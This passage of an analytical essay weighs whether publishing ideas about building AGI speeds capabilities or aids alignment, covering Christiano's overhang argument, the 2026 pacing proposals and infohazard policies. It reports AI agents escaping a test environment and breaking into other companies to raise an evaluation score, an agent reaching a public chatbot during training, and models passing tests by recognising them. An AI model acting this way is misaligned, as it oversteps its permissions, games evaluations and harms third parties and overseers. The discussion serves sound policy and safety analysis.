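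Taylor answered that this rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that would tell an outsider almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let researchers say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. She suspected that the rule served to isolate people, but her evidence doesn't establish that, because an overcautious manager or staff who wanted one simple rule could have produced the same policy. Her narrower objection is convincing, since the rule made collaboration harder and protected very little.

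*A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment as a Field* describes a central organisation that is open internally but closed to outsiders, which would avoid most of these problems. It concludes that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in that role. A better-run organisation might, but it would still lack the outside critics whose absence MIRI had listed as a drawback.

### Alignment research by AI agents

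A commenter on Byrnes's post questioned an assumption behind all these arguments, that people do the alignment research. In the commenter's rough model, AI systems do most research shortly before AGI, so the share of that research that concerns alignment is what matters. If three companies had the best models and one of them cared mainly about safety, about a third of the automated research would be on alignment. If five less careful companies joined them over the next two years, the share would fall to an eighth. The commenter called the idea speculative. It works only if AI systems can produce useful insights about alignment and people can trust them to do so.

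There is now some evidence on the first assumption. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had mitigated alignment failures. Agents had already run post-training without help, and developers use post-training to change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. So although implementing ideas now takes less work, which makes outside ideas about capabilities more likely to be tried, the same should be true of ideas about alignment.

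This strengthens the case for publishing alignment ideas, though probably more for some ideas than for others. Agents do best when they have a number to improve. If a model flatters its users or breaks a stated rule, researchers can count how often this happens, and an agent can try one published remedy after another. But a model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test would also get a perfect score, so the agent might have produced Byrnes's superficial repair without anybody noticing. The conceptual work that Leake and MIRI consider most important has no such score, and agents judged evidence poorly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended research questions.

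Published alignment ideas therefore probably reach experiments faster than they did in 2019, at least when they address measurable failures. Before a remedy reaches the models people use, a company still has to decide to spend computing power on it and accept any loss of performance or delay. Agents don't remove that step, and they can test published ideas about capabilities just as quickly as ideas about alignment.

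## How open discussion could slow capabilities research

Discussion could also delay AGI, an effect the formula for the expected speed-up can't capture because its result is never negative. If researchers use up the easy improvements early, later progress may be harder. Developers or governments that hear a warning about an approach may hold back from pursuing it. A capable team may also spend years on a publicly recommended approach that fails.

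### Days gained now and days returned later

Christiano set out the first of these possibilities in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, where he defended publishing evaluations of language-model agents even if that helped people improve the agents. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, a small extra investment could improve AI a great deal. Christiano compared this overhang of untapped improvements to dry tinder. Once the incentives grew, companies would invest heavily in agents and developers would make all the easy improvements in a rush, but there would be fewer left to make if some had been made earlier.

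He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and had sympathy for estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days in 2023. If $r$ is the number of days returned and $v$ is the value of a later day, measured in present days, then

$$\text{net cost of a day gained now}=1-r\times v$$

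With his guesses this is $1-0.5\times 2=0$, so the half-day returned is worth exactly as much as the day lost. The sign changes as soon as either guess moves:

| Days returned ($r$) | Value of a later day ($v$) | Net cost, in present days | AGI comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 days |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 (a gain) | 0.5 days |
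| 0.9 | 2 | −0.8 (a gain) | 0.1 days |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 days |

In the last column, AGI still arrives sooner even where the net cost is zero or negative. Publication would delay it only if $r$ were greater than 1, which is outside Christiano's range. So his argument gives a reason to expect slower progress later, and perhaps to accept a small speed-up, but not to expect AGI to arrive later.

The value of $r$ also depends on the kind of progress. Christiano noted that $r$ has to average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings AGI forward by exactly a day. It is above zero for neglected areas, since they can expand easily later, and below zero for crowded ones. He thought $r$ was probably above zero for software and well below zero for better or more plentiful computing hardware.

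He had two reasons for $v$. The first is that technical work on risk should grow quickly as AI becomes dangerous, and researchers will then be able to study systems much closer to the ones they worry about. The second is that governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He considered the objection that most useful policy work comes from altruists who would do about the same amount regardless of AI's capabilities, but found it implausible because both the quantity and quality of that work had risen.

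Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, has since made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn much more from current models. If he is right, Christiano's $v$ was well above 1 in 2023. But some of those valuable later days have now arrived, so by the same reasoning, losing a day now is much worse than losing one in 2023.

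Christiano did not recommend speeding agents up on purpose. He thought the world would have been safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more people and a larger number of worse computers, because further scaling would then have been prohibitively expensive and easier to regulate. By 2023 he expected further acceleration to do more harm than good, because society had begun to adapt to AI in earnest and companies were already set to scale up enormously.

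### The momentum objection

In a footnote, Christiano mentioned people who believe instead that progress has momentum, so a day gained now leads to more gains later. He had not seen anyone lay out this view, and thought that both theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI favoured his own. The case for momentum is easy to make, though. A better product earns money that pays for chips and staff, and its success draws students into the field. Once AI systems can do part of the research, a better system also speeds up work on its successor. In that case $r$ is negative, as in the last row of the table.

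*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps show when the research loop would have this effect by modeling two ways for AI progress to feed back into AI research. The first is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The second is efficiency, how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit progress.

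Suppose a project has ten tasks, done one after another, that each take a person one day. If AI does eight of them instantly, the project takes two days instead of ten. Teaching the AI to do a ninth task would then halve the remaining time, but making it more efficient at the eight it already does would not save any.

Improvements that let agents take over another research task are the kind most likely to speed up further progress, which complicates Christiano's choice of agents as an example. He considered them an unusually favourable case because so few people were investing in them.

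Investment since 2023 doesn't clearly favour either view. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported spending a total of about $150 billion on capital investment in 2023 and well over $200 billion in 2024, with much of the increase going to data centres for AI. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Success evidently attracted more money, as the momentum view implies. But Christiano also expected spending to rise quickly, and he predicted that early spending would make later expansion harder.

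If laboratories bought every available AI chip, they would get an immediate boost, but the next boost would have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. There are some signs of such a shortage. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because its GPT-6 Astra model was using so much computing power. The shortage is real, but it has not visibly slowed progress. Amodei writes in his essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

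That is one executive's judgment, and nobody knows how fast AI would be advancing now if companies had invested less in 2023. Still, half a day looks like too high an estimate of the time returned by publishing an idea about agents today. Agents are no longer neglected, and by Christiano's rule, an area that has become crowded returns less time, or even loses more. The overhang argument remains plausible for areas that companies have ignored but would have discovered later anyway.

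### Public warnings about AI that builds AI

Christiano also thought that information would affect restraint more than speed, because the people who most wanted to scale AI were already pushing so hard that they were short of chips, money and trained scientists. Exciting a few more people would add little. Those already scaling AI also knew the models well. Governments and the public did not, and he thought their responses depended more on clear information and agreement among experts. The exception was after what he called major warning shots, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, when information about capabilities would matter less for policy.

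The debate of 2026 is the best test so far, because it concerned a particular development path and the laboratories themselves conducted much of it. On this path, AI systems take over AI research and help build better successors, which do the research even faster. The danger was still remote when a commenter defended publishing this idea in 2019, but by 2026 the laboratories were describing this path as work in progress.

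On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as a preparation in case slowing became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but its statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

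Amodei went further in September. He wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
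3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping its promises but wouldn't slow anything by itself.

The third contribution was *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Chan and Winter wrote it with colleagues including Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions, possibly producing years of progress within months.

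The paper also lists limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns as factors that could prevent an intelligence explosion. It proposes auditors inside companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and the power to stop dangerous experiments, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

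Governments did not impose the limits. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* had called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Elon Musk supported pacing but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That might reduce misuse, but research would continue at the same speed and fewer people could see it.

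### How much of the slowing came from discussion

OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after an accident. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to raise their score in a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also attributed a pause in frontier training to an unreleased model's escape, and reported that OpenAI was moving resources to safety.

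OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later wrote that it had done so to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, connects this pause with a series of incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

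OpenAI would probably have stopped to repair its defences even if nobody had discussed AI that builds AI, because a company whose software attacks other businesses has legal and commercial reasons to do so. Discussion may have made the pauses longer or broader, but there is no good way to measure that. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. By then former researchers had issued widely read warnings, employees had resigned and OpenAI had disclosed what its agents did, so it is hard to separate the effects of discussion from the effects of events.

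Anthropic offers better evidence that open discussion can slow capabilities research. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News, he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety and alignment before it trained the next generation. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover part of the lost time.

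Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A fixed wait has more effect when the research cycle is shorter. If each generation of models takes 90 days to produce the next, an extra 14 days lengthens the cycle by at most 16%, and by less if staff and older models keep working during the wait. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the same wait could double it. The measure therefore probably slows Anthropic little at present, but it would matter a lot in the situation that Chan and colleagues describe.

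Even this is weak evidence that public arguments persuade developers, because Amodei, who made the public case for pacing, also runs the company that slowed down. His essay may have announced a conclusion he had already reached privately. His two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration he was seeing in AI research. Alberto noted that some readers suspected marketing ahead of the stock-market listing, although the postponement continued after the shares started trading.

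There is clearer evidence that one company influenced another on evaluators. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay and said that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described another way for such practices to spread. He asked people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became much more interested in it. This is his own account, and it concerns safety practices in general. He also admitted that being ahead, which strengthens this influence, speeds up the field.

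Public commitments may matter most in what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, where two companies might both prefer to slow down together, but each gains if it continues while the other waits. The July letter let employees see how many people at rival companies shared their concern, but it couldn't show whether the companies would keep an agreement. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

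OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based partly on a measure called perplexity. This is the loss $L$ from the scaling laws in another form:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among roughly seven equally likely continuations of a text. OpenAI published its models' progress on this measure, despite its value to competitors, to help establish a common standard. But InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the figures, and that Pachocki acknowledged that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Publishing the figures could also have the opposite effect from the one OpenAI wanted if rivals use them to judge how far behind they are and hurry to catch up.

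By early December 2026, Amodei was still only outlining a possible US law, which would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. The slowing plausibly due to open discussion is therefore limited to most of a 14-day wait, a much smaller share of OpenAI's pauses, and part of a six-week postponement at one company, which other research there partly offset. Nobody can yet tell whether any of this will delay AGI, because rivals may use the time to catch up.

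Public discussion may still have affected how the companies responded to the accidents. Without years of argument about self-improving AI, OpenAI and its rivals might have treated the break-in at Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure. This effect is plausible, but it would have come mostly from discussion long before 2026, and we can't tell from the pauses how large it was.

### Effort spent on paths that fail

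A public argument for a bad idea could slow capabilities research by drawing in people who would otherwise have worked on a better one. There is very little evidence that this has happened to a capable team. Many researchers spent their careers on Bayesian networks or brain emulation without producing AGI, but most of them wanted to diagnose diseases or understand the brain. A team has been diverted only if it abandoned a more productive route to AGI because of something it read.

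The best candidate for published advice that slowed capabilities research is the mistaken 2020 rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more training text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power, but with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests. Laboratories had been wasting computing power for about two years, partly because they trusted published advice. But the 2020 research also encouraged companies to spend more on larger models, so it probably sped up capabilities research far more than the error slowed it down.

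Large laboratories also test several approaches at once and can drop one that fails in small experiments. AI agents reduce the work those experiments take, so a bad suggestion wastes less of a team's time than it used to. A suggestion whose flaw shows up only in very large training runs could still be expensive, but few outsiders could come up with one convincing enough for a laboratory to try at that scale.

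The possibility of slowing capabilities research is also not a good reason to promote a path that one expects to fail, because a misleading argument could easily waste more time in the smaller field of alignment research than in the laboratories.

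## Weighing a single disclosure

Someone with a draft post about how to build AGI has to decide what to do with it long before anyone can know its effects. They can still make a rough estimate, starting from the formula for the expected speed-up and changing it in two ways. The chance that somebody reads the post becomes the chance that a capable team newly takes up the idea because of it, which also covers a team that had known the idea for years and never tried it. The counterfactual speed-up splits into two numbers, because a laboratory can get one result months earlier without building AGI months earlier:

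$$E=p_{\text{take up}}\times p_{\text{implement}}\times p_{\text{work}}\times d\times s$$

- $p_{\text{take up}}$ is the chance that at least one capable team starts work on the idea because of the post.
- $p_{\text{implement}}$ is the chance that the team then builds it correctly.
- $p_{\text{work}}$ is the chance that a correct version improves the team's systems.
- $d$ is the number of days by which the team beats independent discovery.
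- $s$ is the share of those days that reaches the date of AGI. It is 1 if AGI is waiting only for this idea, and close to 0 if chips or money would hold AGI up anyway.

Each probability again assumes that the steps before it have happened.

### Three cases with invented numbers

Nobody has measured these inputs for a real post, so every input in this table is invented.

| | Repeated claim | Obscure combination | Tested recipe |
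|---|---|---|---|
| What the author publishes | A post repeating that scaled-up deep learning leads to AGI | An argument that two little-known techniques would fit together | A training method with results and code |
| A team takes it up | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The team implements it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| It works | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Days gained | 30 | 180 | 60 |
| Share that reaches AGI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
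| Expected speed-up | 0.0075 days (about 11 minutes) | 0.108 days (about 2.6 hours) | 1.68 days |

The repeated claim is very unlikely to be taken up because the companies that can afford to scale are already scaling. The combination is unlikely to work because most ideas fail even with correct code. But few people are looking for it, so the estimate is that somebody else would have taken 180 days to find it. The recipe comes with code, so a team can try it quickly, but the field is crowded and somebody else would probably have found it within two months.

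The recipe's expected speed-up is 224 times that of the repeated claim, mostly because a team is 80 times as likely to take it up. Once taken up, the recipe is also 1.4 times as likely to be implemented and would save twice as many days ($80\times 1.4\times 2=224$). People in the 2021 LessWrong thread disagreed about how likely a team is to take up an idea, and one had come to think over the years that more important people in AI read the forum than they had assumed. But even if the chance of a team taking up the repeated claim were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the claim's expected speed-up would be less than two hours.

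The recipe gains only a third as many days as the obscure combination, but a team is much more likely to build it and get it to work. Removing the code and settings from a paper lowers both chances, and may also lower the chance that anyone tries the idea at all.

The share that reaches AGI is the same in every column, so changing it changes all the totals but not the order of the three cases. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that AGI needs new insights more than chips might use a share of 1 for an important idea, which would raise the total for the obscure combination to about 26 hours. Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on chips might use 0.01, which would lower it to about 16 minutes.

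The other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose each of the five could easily be three times too high or too low, and that the errors are independent. They partly cancel, and the total is then typically off by a factor of about

$$3^{\sqrt{5}}\approx 12$$

This gives a range of about 13 minutes to about 30 hours for the obscure combination, almost as wide as the gap between the repeated claim and the recipe. The method can therefore distinguish minutes from days, but it is too imprecise to support a decision that depends on the difference between two hours and five.

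It also helps to check whether the inputs would make sense if applied to everybody's work. Christiano remarked in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the causes named by people extremely concerned about acceleration often seem to explain far more than 100% of the variation in the pace of progress. One year's published research can hardly bring AGI forward by much more than a year. At 1.68 days each, 217 recipes would add up to a year. Machine-learning researchers publish far more papers with code than that, so the invented inputs can fit only an unusually influential recipe. For a typical one, the chance that a capable team takes it up must be much lower than 0.8.

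### Why the average hides the danger

No single post like the obscure combination would bring AGI forward by 2.6 hours. The chance that a team takes it up, implements it and succeeds is

$$0.3\times 0.2\times 0.1=0.006$$

Out of a thousand such posts, 994 would have no effect, and six would each bring AGI forward by 18 days. If someone published a hundred of them, there would be a 55% chance that none had any effect, so a long record of harmless posts is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

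The real distribution is probably more uneven than this, since ideas differ in how much they matter as well as in whether they work. Suppose one post contains an idea that is certain to work, is the only thing missing for AGI, and would otherwise have taken five more years to find. With the same chances that a team takes it up and implements it, its expected speed-up is

$$0.3\times 0.2\times 1\times 1825\times 1\approx 110\text{ days}$$

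That is slightly more than the thousand ordinary posts combined. The example is extreme, but Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that two innovations accounted for most of the progress they could reconstruct in the history of language models.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described the same difficulty in interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. The commenter was discussing H3, a network design whose inventors had drawn on interpretability findings. As far as the commenter knew, using such findings had not yet produced an advance that lasted as networks grew. But because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect. The commenter thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

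An author can look for signs that their own idea is unusual, since knowing what posts usually do won't solve this problem. It is a warning sign if the idea's advantage has grown with network size in tests, or if the idea is easy to try and the author has good evidence that hardly anyone else is working on it. An untested hunch about a popular approach has neither sign.

### The benefit on the other side

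Leake's test compares the expected speed-up of AGI with the expected time that publication saves in alignment research. Only time saved on work that everything else is waiting for should count, because an earlier AGI takes time away from every alignment researcher. Under this test, the three cases break even as follows:

- The repeated claim needs a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 75 days.
- The obscure combination needs a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 108 days.
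- The tested recipe needs a 1 in 100 chance of saving 168 days.

A post in the first group doesn't have to be very good to be worth publishing, because it might persuade one alignment researcher to study large neural networks instead of a kind of system that nobody will build. A recipe that only makes training cheaper would usually fail the test, since it is hard to see which alignment problem it would help solve.

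Christiano is one of the few people to have put a number on the comparison. In what he called "a wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information about AI systems' capabilities at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He had in mind information such as test tasks, evaluation results, and descriptions of what a model does well or badly. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and may wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use.

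Christiano's ratio doesn't apply to a post about a new way to build AGI. Reports on existing models mostly inform people outside the laboratories, but a new design gives developers something they can use without giving regulators a system to examine. His ratio did cover small improvements in agent design, but only where it was hard to report an evaluation without revealing them.

The ratio also depends on Christiano's view that slower progress later would partly offset faster progress now. Without that assumption, the ratio should be lower. Christiano had also encouraged the evaluation team whose publications he was defending. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his arguments pointed the same way, but said he had supported the team's work because he already believed those arguments.

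### Whether a speaker who is probably wrong can speak freely

In the 2019 exchange, both sides more or less accepted that disclosure does less harm when the speaker is likely to be wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that an idea is right, and $H$ the number of days by which publishing it would bring AGI forward if it is. If the idea is wrong, critics have a chance $c$ of finding the mistake, which would save alignment researchers $B$ days. Publishing is then worthwhile if

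$$(1-q)\times c\times B>q\times H$$

With invented values of $H=10$, $B=100$ and $c=0.1$, publishing an idea that has a 10% chance of being right brings an expected benefit of 9 days and an expected harm of 1 day. At 50%, both are 5 days. At 90%, the benefit is 1 day and the harm is 9. Byrnes's reason for silence is that his opinions are either wrong or dangerous. Whether this supports silence therefore depends on which he thinks is more likely. If his opinions are mostly wrong, it is a better reason to publish them than to withhold them.

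The commenter with the idea about music replied that the more consequential sharing a belief seems, the more important it is to find out whether the belief is true. The commenter imagined someone who thinks that combining X and Y would produce AGI, and who would expect to have five more years before AGI if it wouldn't. A five-year error would affect which problems alignment researchers choose and how much they hurry.

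This reply is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter. An idea that could bring AGI much closer has a large $H$, but a mistaken belief in it also has a large $B$. If both become ten times larger, the break-even point doesn't change. An idea's importance is therefore a reason to think harder about publishing it, but doesn't favor either choice. The decision depends more on $c$, and on whether a few private critics would be about as likely as the public to find the mistake.

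People can also misuse the argument from error by counting their doubts twice. The estimate of 2.6 hours already includes the obscure combination's 0.1 chance of working, so the author can't dismiss that estimate on the grounds that the idea is probably wrong.

And what is true of one speaker may not be true of a community. Suppose 50 people each publish a different theory of how to build AGI, and each theory has an independent 2% chance of being right. Every one of them can truthfully say that they are almost certainly wrong, but the chance that at least one is right is

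$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

A laboratory would still have to work out which of the 50 theories is right, or test them all, although AI agents make this easier for theories it can test on small models.

### The 2021 test

In the 2021 thread, one participant distinguished a short timeline from the reasons for it, in effect proposing a test that needs no numbers. Under this test, an author should worry only if the path to AGI in the post is little known, or if it is known but doubted and the post makes a new case for it.

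In the formula, an obscure path can have a large $d$, and new evidence for a doubted path can make a team much more likely to pursue it. An author can apply the test in a minute, and it correctly clears the repeated claim.

It has two weaknesses, though. It doesn't require an author to consider whether anyone could build the idea or whether it would work, so it flags a vague guess about an obscure path as well as a promising one. It also raises no concern about a tested recipe for an approach that everybody already accepts, even though that recipe speeds up AGI the most of the three invented cases. The participant was thinking of people who explain their timelines, and they rarely publish recipes.

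The answer can also change over time. In 2021 many companies still doubted the scaling hypothesis, so publishing a good new argument for it would have been a concern under the test. The same argument would pass today.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into three levels. Only people on a written list may know about a *secret* project. A *private* project is open to certain groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a *public* project. Each secret or private project has a document that records who knows about it and which parts they may discuss more freely. A coordinator, then Conjecture's head, Connor Leahy, knows all the secrets and settles doubtful cases.

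Conjecture makes a project secret from the start if it could conceivably improve capabilities. To make private work public, every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano as two of these outsiders. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job.

The policy covers attention hazards as well as technical ideas. Staff should not reveal that Conjecture is using a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so, because a competitor might then take the technique more seriously.

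Conjecture keeps secrets even from its own staff for a simple reason. If each of 30 people has a chance $r$ of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that none of them leaks anything is $r^{30}$:

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity. It wrote that researchers benefit a lot from asking many people about their work, and that 99% of ideas are not solutions but "brain food", valuable only if people share them. It also said that ideas are very hard to track, so it preferred to restrict whole projects. This is easier to manage, but it keeps a lot of harmless material secret along with the dangerous part.

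The policy suits a company that runs experiments and can fire people, but a lone writer with a high-level idea has no project to restrict and no coordinator to ask.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's case-by-case approach

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) thought that no general rule would work for publishing interpretability work. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, they recommended comparing how much each piece of work helps alignment with how much it could help capabilities. They suggested publishing low-risk work widely and at first showing high-risk work only to a few trusted people and organisations.

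They described three ways in which interpretability could help capabilities. A finding might directly show how to build a better network. It might also give someone else the idea for one, as had apparently happened twice with Anthropic's research on how language models continue repeated patterns. Finally, better tools might let developers see sooner whether a change had worked. Even so, in 2023 they believed interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities, and that most advances had come from broad insights and trial and error.

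That judgment may already be out of date. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, many fundamental improvements have come from long study of attention, the part of a language model that weighs earlier words when predicting the next one. Much of that study was informal and relied partly on intuition, so whether it counts against Hobbhahn and Chan depends on how broadly one defines interpretability.

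Their approach is more useful than a yes-or-no rule because it distinguishes between kinds of work and sizes of audience. A fundamental insight into how networks compute is riskier to share than a method for detecting whether a network has represented some fact, and another example of a known finding carries very little risk. An author can send a draft to a few colleagues, post it on a forum that alignment researchers read, put it on a preprint server or submit it to a conference. A forum post can still spread widely on social media.

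Sorting work in this way is hardest for the research where sorting matters most. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability would probably become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for alignment. If so, alignment researchers have the most reason to withhold the findings they most want to share.

The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much to worry. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people. He preferred the narrower question of whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of the model. He also thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing whether to publish, because work that would do harm if published is probably not worth starting. One commenter argued that only a specific suspicion, such as a physicist's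 suspicion that fission could lead to a bomb, justifies holding back interpretability work.

The rules lead to quite different advice in the three invented cases. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote only about interpretability, so the table extends their approach to other work.

| | Repeated claim | Obscure combination | Tested recipe for an accepted approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 test | No concern | Concern | No concern |
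| Conjecture | Public, unless it reveals what the company is using | Secret by default | Secret by default |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Publish widely | Trusted readers first | Trusted readers first |
| Expected speed-up | 11 minutes | 2.6 hours | 1.68 days |

### When several people hold the same idea

So far, one author decides alone. If several people have had the same dangerous idea, though, it becomes public as soon as any one of them publishes it. Suppose that publishing would be a mistake, and that each of ten people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do it. All ten stay silent with a probability of $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, so the chance that at least one publishes is

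$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 40\%$$

With 30 people, it is 79%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles an auction in which the person who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much. The problem can arise even if nobody in the group is selfish or careless, because the group's behaviour depends on its most optimistic member, and that person tends to be more optimistic in a larger group.

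Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether this had been a mistake.

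The 40% figure assumes that the ten people make mistakes independently. Alignment researchers often read the same forums and know each other, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance would be only 5%. For a real group, the chance would be somewhere in between.

Independent discovery also limits the harm. If ten people outside the laboratories have had an idea, some of the many people inside them have probably had it too, and $d$ is small. The curse is most serious when an idea is common among people who worry about AI risk but rare among developers. If one of the ten stays silent, there is still a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish, so that person's silence prevents at most 63% of the harm.

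Bostrom and colleagues suggested several remedies. The ten can share their reasons, if they know of each other and can do so safely. They can vote, or each can imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. Someone who can't consult the others can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In their model, people's errors are typically as large as the differences between good and bad initiatives. With two people, each should act only if the benefit appears to be at least 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and with four, only if it appears at least as large as a typical error.

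Christiano applied something like the imagined vote to his own case. He agreed that small groups should not act against the consensus about a risk, but he believed that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing information about capabilities. He said he would become more doubtful if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it.

### The cost of too much caution

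Correcting for the curse can also stop people from speaking when they should. Suppose three researchers each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a paper would do good, and each then gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. One of them gets a favourable signal and assumes that the other two would publish if theirs were favourable too. This researcher's choice matters only if neither of the others publishes, which would mean that both got unfavourable signals. One favourable and two unfavourable signals leave a 30% chance that the paper would do good, so the researcher doesn't publish.

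But all three might have favourable indications, in which case the chance that the paper would do good is about 93%. If each still makes the same assumption about the others, nobody publishes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* sets out the general form of this reasoning, in which someone who thinks a paper would be good may stay silent without knowing what the others think. The three could avoid the mistake by talking to each other.

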